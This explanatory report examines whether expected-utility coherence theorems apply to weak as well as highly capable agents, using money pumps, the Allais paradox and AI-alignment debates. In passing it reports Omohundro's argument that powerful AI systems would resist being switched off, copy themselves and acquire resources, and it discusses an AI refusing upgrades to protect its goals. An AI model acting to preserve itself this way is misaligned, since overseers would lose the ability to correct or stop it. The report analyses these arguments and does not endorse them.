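# Does expected-utility reasoning apply to weak agents or only to highly capable ones?

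## What does it mean for expected-utility reasoning to apply to an agent?

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants that outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Philosophers use the theory as an account of rational choice, economists use it to model buyers and investors, and some AI researchers use it to predict what very capable machines would do.

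Expected-utility reasoning grew out of gambling. According to Buchak's *Decision Theory*, Blaise Pascal proposed in letters to Pierre Fermat that a gamble is worth its average payout. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, arguing that an extra coin brings less satisfaction the more coins one already has. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though maximising expected utility, even if they have never heard of it.

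That last clause lets the theory apply broadly. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) drew on results of this kind to argue that almost every "sufficiently powerful" AI system would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, even if its only goal were to play chess. This claim is about agents in general and depends on their having consistent preferences. Thermostats, cats, people and chess programs all choose in some sense, but it is far from obvious that the same mathematics applies to all of them.

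### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

An agent prefers A to B if it ranks A above B, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. A lottery is an option whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry. (A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.) A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. If a lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

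EU(L) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, with a utility of 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, with a utility of 0, and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't, with a utility of 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

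Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is now the better choice. Expected-utility reasoning therefore requires the distances between outcomes as well as their ranking.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to measure those distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a holidaymaker who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The holidaymaker compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the two seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.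 With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it has a utility of 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Because the choice of scale is arbitrary, one person's utility of 4 can't be compared with another's. The procedure also doesn't require the preferences to be selfish.

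### The four axioms

The holiday exercise takes for granted that people value lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern earned that assumption by deriving it from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
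- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B in the agent's eyes.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. That function is unique once its zero and unit are chosen. The mathematics is beyond doubt, since Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, proved both the existence and the uniqueness of the utility function in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. But people dispute what the theorem implies about real agents. From here on, coherence means conformity to these axioms.

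The continuity axiom implies that a person would accept some chance of death for ten dollars. This can sound wrong at first, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they would never take that risk will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

People famously break the independence axiom. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. It involves drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, a person can take $2,400 for certain or a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. In the second choice, both options are gambles. One pays $2,400 on 34 tickets, the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, and the remaining tickets in each pay nothing. Many of the same people choose the gamble that pays $2,500. If the utility of winning nothing is zero,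 the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both, however cautious or greedy the person is.

The theorem also takes its probabilities as given, though outside games of chance they are often unknown. In 1954, Leonard Savage removed this limit by giving axioms for preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts. He showed that preferences that satisfy them determine the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. For example, if someone would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize, we can infer that they think heads is more likely.

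### Three cities and a taxi

The usual argument for conforming to expected-utility reasoning is that incoherent agents end up worse off. Omohundro's talk used the example of a driver who keeps circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a similar loop in California and adds a fare.

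A traveller in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi there. Once there, the traveller would rather be in San Jose and pays another $50. In San Jose, the traveller would rather be in Berkeley and pays a third $50 to return. The traveller is now back in Berkeley, $150 poorer, and perhaps ready to go round again. No utilities fit these preferences, because each city would need a higher number than the one the traveller left to get there, so Berkeley would need a higher number than itself.

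Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. The traveller has also followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Here, staying put would have left the traveller in the same city with $150 more.

As Arbital acknowledges, the loss counts as a loss only if the traveller has a coherent preference for money, or for what money buys, alongside the circular preferences about cities. Any of the six strict orderings of the three cities would stop the circling, so the argument gives no reason to prefer Berkeley to San Jose or the reverse. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses pizza toppings and a penny to make the same point, that the argument rules out a self-defeating pattern of choices but not any particular taste.

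### Three senses of "applies"

Someone who claims that expected-utility theory applies to an agent might mean that the theory is a standard by which the agent ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Violations of the standard do not alone show that it is wrong. The many people who choose as Allais described, for example, may be choosing badly.

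They might instead mean that the agent's choices are the ones that would maximise some utility function, whether or not the agent computes one. Such an agent is an as-if maximiser. The classic illustration is Milton Friedman's expert billiard player, from a 1953 essay quoted in the economics magazine Evonomics. The player shoots as if working out the angles from formulas. We expect this because someone who couldn't reach essentially the same result wouldn't be an expert, not because anyone supposes the player does the calculations.

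Or they might mean that the agent internally holds quantities that work like probabilities and values, and combines them to select an action. This is a much stronger claim than that the agent's choices fit the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the step from being representable as a maximiser to really having those probabilities and utilities the "Reality Condition", and reports a serious objection to it. Any agent that can be represented as maximising expected utility can also be represented as doing something else with beliefs that break the laws of probability, so the choices alone don't settle which description is right.

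According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists treat them as summaries of preference. Okasha favours the psychological reading for describing behaviour but thinks normative uses of the theory require the economists' reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists even where the aim is to explain choices by beliefs and desires. A prediction of what an unfamiliar agent will do depends first on how well the theory fits its behaviour, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. The mechanism matters when circumstances change, because an observer who knows only that past choices fit some utility function has little reason to expect the fit to continue.

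A thermostat, a cat and a human planner show how far the three senses can separate.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees fits the theory perfectly, because it behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees and chose whether to heat it accordingly. But this fit is easy to achieve, since the device has two options and never faces a gamble, so it has no opportunity to violate Independence. It only compares two temperatures and contains nothing like a probability. It can fail its owner, but it cannot deliberate, so it makes little sense to tell it how it ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "agent" for things that can deliberate, while the looser use here covers anything that selects among actions, so that simple cases are included. If a warm lamp beside the sensor keeps the heating off while the room freezes, anyone who thought the thermostat wanted a warm room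 must now say that it wants a warm sensor.

Whether a cat's behaviour fits expected-utility theory depends on how an observer describes its options. Suppose the cat scratches at the door to go out, and ten minutes later scratches to come in. If the options are described by location, it seems to prefer outdoors to indoors and indoors to outdoors, which no utility function allows. But it may want a change of scene, in which case its choices are consistent. Buchak warns that an observer who can describe options as finely as they like can make any behaviour count as maximising utility, and so learns nothing by doing it. Like the thermostat, the cat cannot take the theory as advice. But its brain may well hold learned estimates of where the mice are and how much a mouse is worth, so it might do something like the theory's calculations internally even though its overall behaviour fits the theory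 badly.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1,000,000 and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred. If Robert saves as many lives as the budget permits, his spending will look as if he had put a consistent price on a life, setting aside complications from options that cost more than the remaining budget. He may have no such price in mind, and might be horrified at the suggestion, so his choices can fit expected-utility theory without his calculating expected utilities. A different Robert might have a spreadsheet of probabilities and values, but meet the child, pay for the transplant and cancel the training. If he still aimed to save as many lives as possible,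 his choice did not fit the theory even though he had the means to calculate, and the theory fully applies to him as a standard because he could have understood the criticism and acted on it. How much of that standard anyone can be expected to meet is a separate question. Herbert Simon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, wanted a theory of rational behaviour suited to the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have.

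Claims that expected-utility reasoning applies to powerful agents can shift from one sense of "applies" to another. Omohundro starts from a theorem that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation. He later claims that AI systems will want to have an explicit utility function and protect it from change. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. It rests on a separate argument that systems able to rewrite themselves would want their later versions to keep the same goals.

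### The question

The question of whether expected-utility reasoning applies to weak agents or only to strong ones combines three separate properties. An agent is capable to the extent that it can bring about a wide range of difficult results, whatever its preferences are like. It is coherent to the extent that it conforms to the expected-utility axioms. It is highly optimised if strong and general pressure, from outside or from the agent itself, has shaped it and removed wasteful behaviour.

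Coherence and capability can vary separately. The thermostat is coherent over its two options but can do almost nothing. Humans built nuclear reactors despite making the inconsistent choices Allais described. According to Arbital, enough optimisation should produce agents that look coherent to us, but a system might become capable in another way. For example, someone could run a fixed set of known algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power and prevent the system from improving itself or building successors. That system might be very powerful and still have circular preferences.

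Between weak and highly capable agents, there is also the threshold agent, the least capable agent that could still produce the significant effect under discussion, such as cornering a market or disabling a power grid. At the upper extreme is Omohundro's fully rational agent, a limit that a self-improving system approaches as it removes its own irrationalities, provided that removing them doesn't take too many resources. At the lower extreme is a thermostat, where a mistaken prediction has only a minor consequence, such as a cold night for someone.

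This case matters because a general claim about influential agents must hold for the first agents to become influential, and those may be only just capable enough to have influence. A result about agents at the limit of capability does not cover them. Because they act first, they could also determine whether more capable agents ever exist.

It is contested whether a threshold agent would already choose its actions by their predicted outcomes. It would not have to be coherent about everything. The traveller who circles between three cities may still consistently prefer to stay alive, and a prediction that this traveller will avoid cliff edges would then be correct. In this report, an agent is relevantly coherent if it is coherent enough, over the outcomes, stakes and time span in question, for a given expected-utility prediction to hold.

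For a given effect large enough to care about and a given prediction from expected-utility theory, the question is whether the least capable agent that could produce the effect is also coherent in the ways that matter for that prediction.

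## Do the coherence theorems say anything about how capable an agent is?

In discussions of AI, a coherence theorem is a result that links consistent choice to maximising expected utility. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Neither it nor Savage's theorem contains a variable for how much the agent knows, how fast it thinks or how much of the world it can change, so the same proofs cover a shopkeeper choosing between two suppliers and a far more capable machine.

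Results about beliefs also apply regardless of capability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Suppose a trader asks this person for one apple and promises 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. The person values the deal at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. It works on a child or a bank if they hold those beliefs and act on them.

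Claims about powerful agents therefore need a premise beyond the theorems. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) sets out the usual reasoning. An agent that departs from expected-utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. We shouldn't expect to spot such a mistake in an agent much smarter than us, because the agent would have spotted it first. So a much smarter agent will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Capability enters only in the second step, which is a prediction about what clever agents notice and fix. Shah, an AI safety researcher, doesn't dispute the conclusion but argues that it is empty.

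### A utility function for twitching

Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of the world up to that point. Shah defines a utility function over a history h and an action a:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy for a hundred steps scores 100 on U, and one that departs from it twice scores 98. Whatever the policy is, following it maximises U. Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows randomly generated instructions. Each behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot either, since it doesn't seem to want anything.

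The theorem does rule out some behavior, such as the choices Allais described, but most of its axioms concern lotteries. If we know the policy and each action leads to one definite result, there are no lotteries, and the only remaining requirement is that preferences over histories be transitive. An observer can always meet that requirement by ranking the history that actually happened above the others.

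Shah argues that restricting the theory to intelligent agents would not exclude the twitching robot, because the robot could be intelligent in one sense. It could have an excellent internal model of the world that predicts the effects of every available action, and still only twitch because the model has no influence on its motors. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the mathematics. Omohundro's argument avoids this problem only because, as Shah notes, Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals.

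The objection also weakens the common warning that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Shah considers a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and that wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The only harm from this error is a stubbed toe. The warning applies only to a much narrower class of utility functions, those that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

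Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise it. Coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. In the comments, Grace distinguished weakly having goals, where outcomes sometimes influence decisions, from strongly having them, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments give a weakly goal-directed agent some reason to become strongly goal-directed, but he disputed the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

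The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different difficulty in the same comments under Grace's post. He said nobody has a good account of what an agent's actual preferences are, as distinct from its behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a video-game character. People can prove theorems about health points within a game, and real people also die if they take enough damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that a health score would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first, and Ngo agreed that it would be useful for that. Both points seem right, since a crude score can be good enough to predict what happens to a patient without helping anyone understand the patient's liver.

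### What counts as an outcome?

Shah's construction works because it lets utility depend on the whole history of the world. If we forbid this, the theory again rules out some behavior, but it also rules out goals that seem sensible.

If outcomes are momentary states of the world, the traveller who pays for taxis around three cities is incoherent, as intended. But some goals can't be expressed as a utility function over momentary states. For example, an author may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No momentary state shows whether the author succeeded, because by the thousandth year the records of the four-hundredth may have burned, or someone may have forged them. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Being more capable wouldn't let either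 of them express their goal this way.

If outcomes are whole histories, the author and the musician have coherent goals again. But so do the traveller, who may like round trips at $150 each, and the robot, which may like twitching. Any stretch of behaviour comes first in some ranking of histories, so no observation could count against the theory.

Even the snapshot version is less strict than it looks, because an agent is never in exactly the same state twice. The traveller who returns to Berkeley is older than when he left. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later, we would normally call that inconsistent, but by the second offer they remember refusing the first. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but the axioms don't specify which differences to ignore. The axioms also allow any behaviour from an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes,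 or from one with strange enough beliefs. For example, the robot might be certain that its twitching prevents a disaster.

One way to repair the theory is to treat two histories as different outcomes only if some optimisation process would favour one over the other. An optimisation process is anything that pushes towards some results over others, such as a person, a firm, natural selection or a procedure for training AI. Presumably nothing in our world favours a robot's random twitches going left-right-right over right-left-right, or the reverse. Those two histories are then the same outcome, so no utility function can rank the exact sequence the robot performed above all others.

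This handles most of the earlier cases well. Readers and publishers could care whether a book finds a reader every year, so the author's goal is still allowed. They could also care about $150, so the traveller's loss is a real difference between outcomes. Some people enjoy riding in circles, so a traveller who circles for fun still counts as coherent, which seems right. The robot is a harder case. It no longer counts as maximising a preference for its own exact twitches, but it still maximises the utility function that rates every outcome equally. To exclude that function, we have to add that the agent isn't indifferent to nearly everything.

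Gustafsson (2022) draws the line differently in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosopher's book-length defence of the axioms. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This also stops people from explaining away every inconsistency, but it requires a view about what it is rational to care about, which he acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory. Both repairs seem workable, but each adds a premise about what agents do or should care about, and neither premise concerns how capable the agent is.

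### A switch that costs a penny

Suppose we agree on what the outcomes are. An agent can then break the axioms, and we can ask what it loses. The Independence axiom is a good test, since so many people violate it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a version of Allais's choices with rounder numbers:

- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
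- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A and, as with the numbered tickets, no utility function fits both preferences.

The second choice is the first choice with a coin flip in front of it. The player gets nothing on heads and 1A or 1B on tails. According to Independence, a coin flip that affects both options equally shouldn't change which one the player prefers.

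To turn this into a loss, imagine a switch with two positions, A and B, which starts at A. Someone will flip a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails gives the player whichever gamble the switch selects, 1A or 1B. Before the flip, the player is therefore choosing between 2A and 2B. They prefer 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between 1A and 1B. They prefer the certain million from 1A, so they pay another penny to move the switch back, and end up two cents poorer than if they had left it alone. If the coin lands heads, they lose only the first penny.

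The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told an earlier version in *The Allais Paradox*, with prizes of $24,000 and $27,000, and concluded that departing from the theory always involves some loss. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* accepts that people can value the pleasant feeling of certainty, but points out that here it lasts one minute, and that the player may be giving up a good chance at another $4 million for it.

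### Agents that see the trades coming

The player in this story treats every choice as if it were the last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to the standard money pump on these grounds, since an agent could look at the whole series of offers before accepting any. A player who does this will realise that if they move the switch to B and the coin lands tails, they will only pay to move it back, so they keep their penny. Their preferences are still inconsistent, but foresight has protected them from the consequences. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that capable agents must be coherent, because foresight is a capability.

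Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump, but he constructs other pumps that work because the agent has foresight. In the switch version of his pump for Independence, the switch now starts at B, and the player may move it to A for free if the coin lands tails. Before the flip, someone offers to glue it at B for a penny. The player knows that without the glue they would move it to A after tails, so refusing the glue effectively means choosing 2A. They prefer 2B, even at the cost of a penny, so they pay. But they could have had 2B for free by refusing the glue and leaving the switch alone.

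A similar design exploits circular preferences. Gustafsson imagines an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean announces three offers in advance. First, the academic can pay $20 to keep the post and receive no further offers. If they refuse, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that, the assistant post. They would accept the assistant post at the last offer because they prefer it to the full one. Knowing this, they would accept the associate post at the second offer. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, so they pay $20 to keep a job they already have.

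The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way out, called resolute choice, in which the agent makes a plan and sticks to it. The player decides at the start to leave the switch at B, refuses the glue, and leaves the switch at B after tails despite now wanting the certain million. Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the player still prefers to move the switch, then leaving it means acting against their own preference. If making the plan changed their preferences, then the old preferences were the problem, which is what the money pump was supposed to show. If making the plan removed their ability to move the switch, they have used an option that wasn't in the original story. And if they value sticking to the plan for its own sake, they are giving weight to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply.

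This may be a good argument that resolute agents are irrational, but it doesn't show that they lose money. Gustafsson relies on the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen from that point, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Even if that is the right standard for reasoning, some agents won't follow it. A person who keeps to plans, or a machine designed to keep to them, still has the penny. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know whether it keeps to its plans, and we can't infer that from how capable it is.

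### Options that an agent can't compare

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* claims that any agent we can't view as maximising expected utility is using dominated strategies. This claim is hardest to defend for the Completeness axiom.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that always picks something can still violate it. Suppose someone can have either a piano or a box of their grandmother's letters, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the piano would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar would settle a choice between two identical banknotes. Many people would still prefer neither, even though they prefer the piano plus a dollar to the piano alone. No utility function can represent preferences with this kind of gap, because the letters would need the same utility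 as both the piano alone and the piano plus a dollar, which must have different utilities.

Such a person might seem easy to exploit. They start with the piano, and a dealer offers them the letters for it. Since they don't prefer the piano, they may agree. The dealer then offers the piano back with a scratch on it. If the scratch is too small to make them prefer the letters, they may agree again and end up with a scratched piano when they could have kept an unscratched one.

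They can avoid this with a simple policy of never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Once they have given up the unscratched piano, they refuse the scratched one and keep the letters. This doesn't go against any of their preferences, because they never preferred the scratched piano to the letters.

The policy works more generally if the agent knows which trades are coming, can look ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. The policy could force the agent to act against a preference only if every option it allowed was worse than one it ruled out. Every available option would then be worse than something the agent had turned down earlier, and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned that down.

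An agent can fail to maximise expected utility without following a dominated strategy, and none of the well-known theorems rules this out. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems contain nothing about losses or exploitation, and Dutch books concern beliefs. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* identifies Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. That theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The essay also describes its own demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs.

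The theorem is fine once we add the word "complete", and mathematicians often leave such assumptions unstated in plain English. But if the aim was to show that capable agents will have complete preferences, we can't start by assuming that they do.

Gustafsson's stronger reply uses a more elaborate series of trades, in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to pay for something it could have kept. But this reply again depends on Decision-Tree Separability, which requires the agent to treat the unscratched piano as irrelevant once it is gone, whereas an agent following the policy remembers it. An agent with a good memory can therefore protect its incomplete preferences better than a forgetful one. Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity and for the full version of Independence also assume Completeness, so they are no stronger than the case for Completeness. The pump against Allais's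 choices doesn't need that assumption.

The policy may also undermine itself. Someone who has swapped the piano for the letters will from then on act as if they prefer the letters to a scratched piano. Each time the agent refuses such a trade, it fills a gap in its preferences, and after enough refusals it might behave as if its preferences were complete. This could take a very long time, though, and it depends on which offers the agent receives.

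### Does exploitation make capable agents coherent?

Many people still find it plausible that incoherent agents suffer avoidable losses, that capable agents don't, and that capable agents are therefore coherent. This argument works only if violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump, and capable agents are immune to all of these money pumps.

No true money-pump argument supports the Continuity axiom, and Gustafsson offers only "almost a money-pump argument". Someone who would never accept any chance of sudden death in return for a second candy bar might pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. An exploiter could collect the penny while giving up almost nothing. But the person isn't guaranteed a loss, since they do get a slightly lower risk, and it isn't obvious that a capable agent would object to the deal. Dropping Continuity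 would leave a weaker theory that predicts less.

Immunity to money pumps may also be worth less than it sounds. An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody operates it, and that somebody has to know the agent's preferences and control the goods it wants. They would often do better with fraud, threats or inside information, and coherent preferences don't protect against those. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that the agent could have put into something else, such as understanding the stock market.

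A company board that votes by majority can have cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol make up a board. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

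An incoherent agent might not want a coherent successor. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its replacement. A coherent replacement must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to turn C into A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

The best response is to make the weaker claim that capable agents will perhaps be only approximately coherent, and mostly in situations they meet often or where someone stands to profit from their mistakes. This seems a reasonable guess, but whether it is true depends on who the agent trades with, how much it loses from its mistakes, and whether anything removes the behaviour that causes them.

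None of those facts comes from a theorem. If a newsagent and a superintelligence both have the preferences Allais described, no utility function fits either of them, and if each considers every choice on its own, both lose the same two cents on the switch. Greater capability might lead an agent to notice and remove its inconsistencies, or it might give the agent the foresight and memory to keep them without losing much money. Anyone who claims that strong agents are more coherent than weak ones needs evidence about which of these happens.

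## Why might optimisation make an agent coherent, and when would it not?

The theorems show how an incoherent agent can lose, but whether real agents keep losing depends on what shapes them. In Arbital's entry *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that strong enough optimisation leaves no mistakes that people can see coming. His argument has five steps:

1. An agent that violates the expected-utility axioms will sometimes do something visibly wasteful, such as paying $150 to ride in a circle.
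2. Strong and general optimisation removes wasteful behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. If humans can predict a particular piece of waste in advance, a better alternative is cheap to find.
4. So humans can't predict any particular large incoherence in a highly optimised agent.
5. If they can't predict any, they should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

Step 1 is too broad, because an agent with foresight or a good memory can violate some axioms without losing anything. But the argument can still work for violations that cause losses.

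Step 2 doesn't require anyone to care about rationality or know the transitivity axiom. A traveller who has paid for three taxis may notice the lost money and do something else next time. The programmers of an AI system would not want it to spend their money on circular trips. Training that rewards a system for the money it has left will also make such trips rarer.

Steps 3 and 4 compare the agent with the people watching it. A novice watching a chess grandmaster can't predict which moves will be blunders, so the novice does best to assume that each move is good. The grandmaster still blunders occasionally, and a strong chess program might predict when. Similarly, a highly optimised agent may be incoherent in ways that people can't foresee.

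For this reason, little follows about weak agents. Adults can predict many of a toddler's mistakes, but the toddler can't correct them. A weak device can still look coherent if its makers removed its faults. For example, an engineer can stop a thermostat from switching the heating on and off every few seconds, a fault the thermostat could never have found itself.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computing power for any real agent. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a certain theorem is to be true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a particular lemma, a smaller result, are both true. Thinking about the lemma suggests a way to prove the theorem, so the agent answers 40%. The two answers are inconsistent, because the theorem and lemma can't be more likely to both be true than the theorem is to be true, yet the agent has learned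 nothing new about the outside world. This example doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim, which is only that people can't predict large violations of coherence in advance, though they may well notice some afterwards.

He also lists ways the argument could fail. An incoherence that doesn't harm the agent isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power to remove. Some kind of optimisation might produce a powerful agent while overlooking one form of incoherence, although the agent itself would then also have to leave that incoherence uncorrected. There may even be something better than probability theory and expected utility that humans haven't discovered yet. He advises developers not to make a system's safety depend on its coherence unless they have a fallback.

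### Will powerful agents be highly optimised?

Even if highly optimised agents look coherent, powerful agents might not be highly optimised. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński argue against this possibility for agents powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives. They suggest that such an agent may already have gone through strong and general optimisation, because the practical ways of making powerful agents tend to involve a lot of it, or that it may optimise itself once it is powerful enough.

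Either route would be enough. Their exception is the system mentioned earlier, which runs known algorithms on enormous computing power but can't improve itself or build successors. They think preventing a system from building successors would be harder than preventing it from improving itself. Humans, for example, can't rewire our brains to do arithmetic better, but we wanted to do it better enough that we built calculators. An AI system that couldn't change its own code might find a similar workaround.

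The first route to coherence acts before an agent becomes powerful, while the second acts only afterwards. An agent that disables a power grid as soon as it reaches the threshold may not have spent any time removing its inconsistencies. The claim that the first influential agents will be coherent therefore depends mostly on the first route.

The second route also assumes that agents would choose to improve themselves. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this is less likely than most people assume, because an AI system would have the same reasons to fear a more capable version of itself as humans have to fear AI systems more capable than they are. This seems a better objection to large upgrades than to small repairs. A system could fear that an upgraded successor would have different goals and still want to stop paying for circular taxi rides. A system that refused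 an upgrade for this reason would also already be choosing by predicted outcomes, so the refusal wouldn't show that it was incoherent.

The meaning of "highly optimised" is less clear. The computer engineer Wei Dai and Rohin Shah argued about it in the comments under *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a post that broadly defended Shah's criticism of coherence arguments. Shah had taken Yudkowsky to believe that if we know an agent is intelligent, we can infer that it maximises expected utility. Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky had explicitly denied this by describing how a cognitively powerful agent might not be highly optimised. Shah accepted that Yudkowsky drew this distinction but wasn't sure what he meant by it. Shah would still bet at even odds that his summary had the gist right, because Yudkowsky's tone suggested that the exception was unlikely.

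Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation. Shah said that on his own reading of the thesis he would have put it above 95%, because nobody finds a powerful agent by chance. But on that reading, Yudkowsky's exception would not be an exception, because known algorithms are already highly optimised. Shah's example was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths very efficiently.

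Shah has a point, and neural networks make it harder to avoid. Training a network sounds like the exception, because developers run a known algorithm on a great deal of computing power. But it also sounds like strong optimisation, because the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its score.

A reader who commented on an older copy of the Arbital entry *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* suggested that "general" could mean pressure along many dimensions, but doubted that most agents powerful enough to matter would have faced such pressure. Someone could build a powerful system from a thousand algorithms, each excellent at one job, as Dijkstra's algorithm is, without anyone checking that the system's choices in one job are consistent with its choices in another. If this is what "general" means, the thesis makes a real claim, but nobody has said how to measure the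 property to which Yudkowsky gave 75%.

### A force towards coherence

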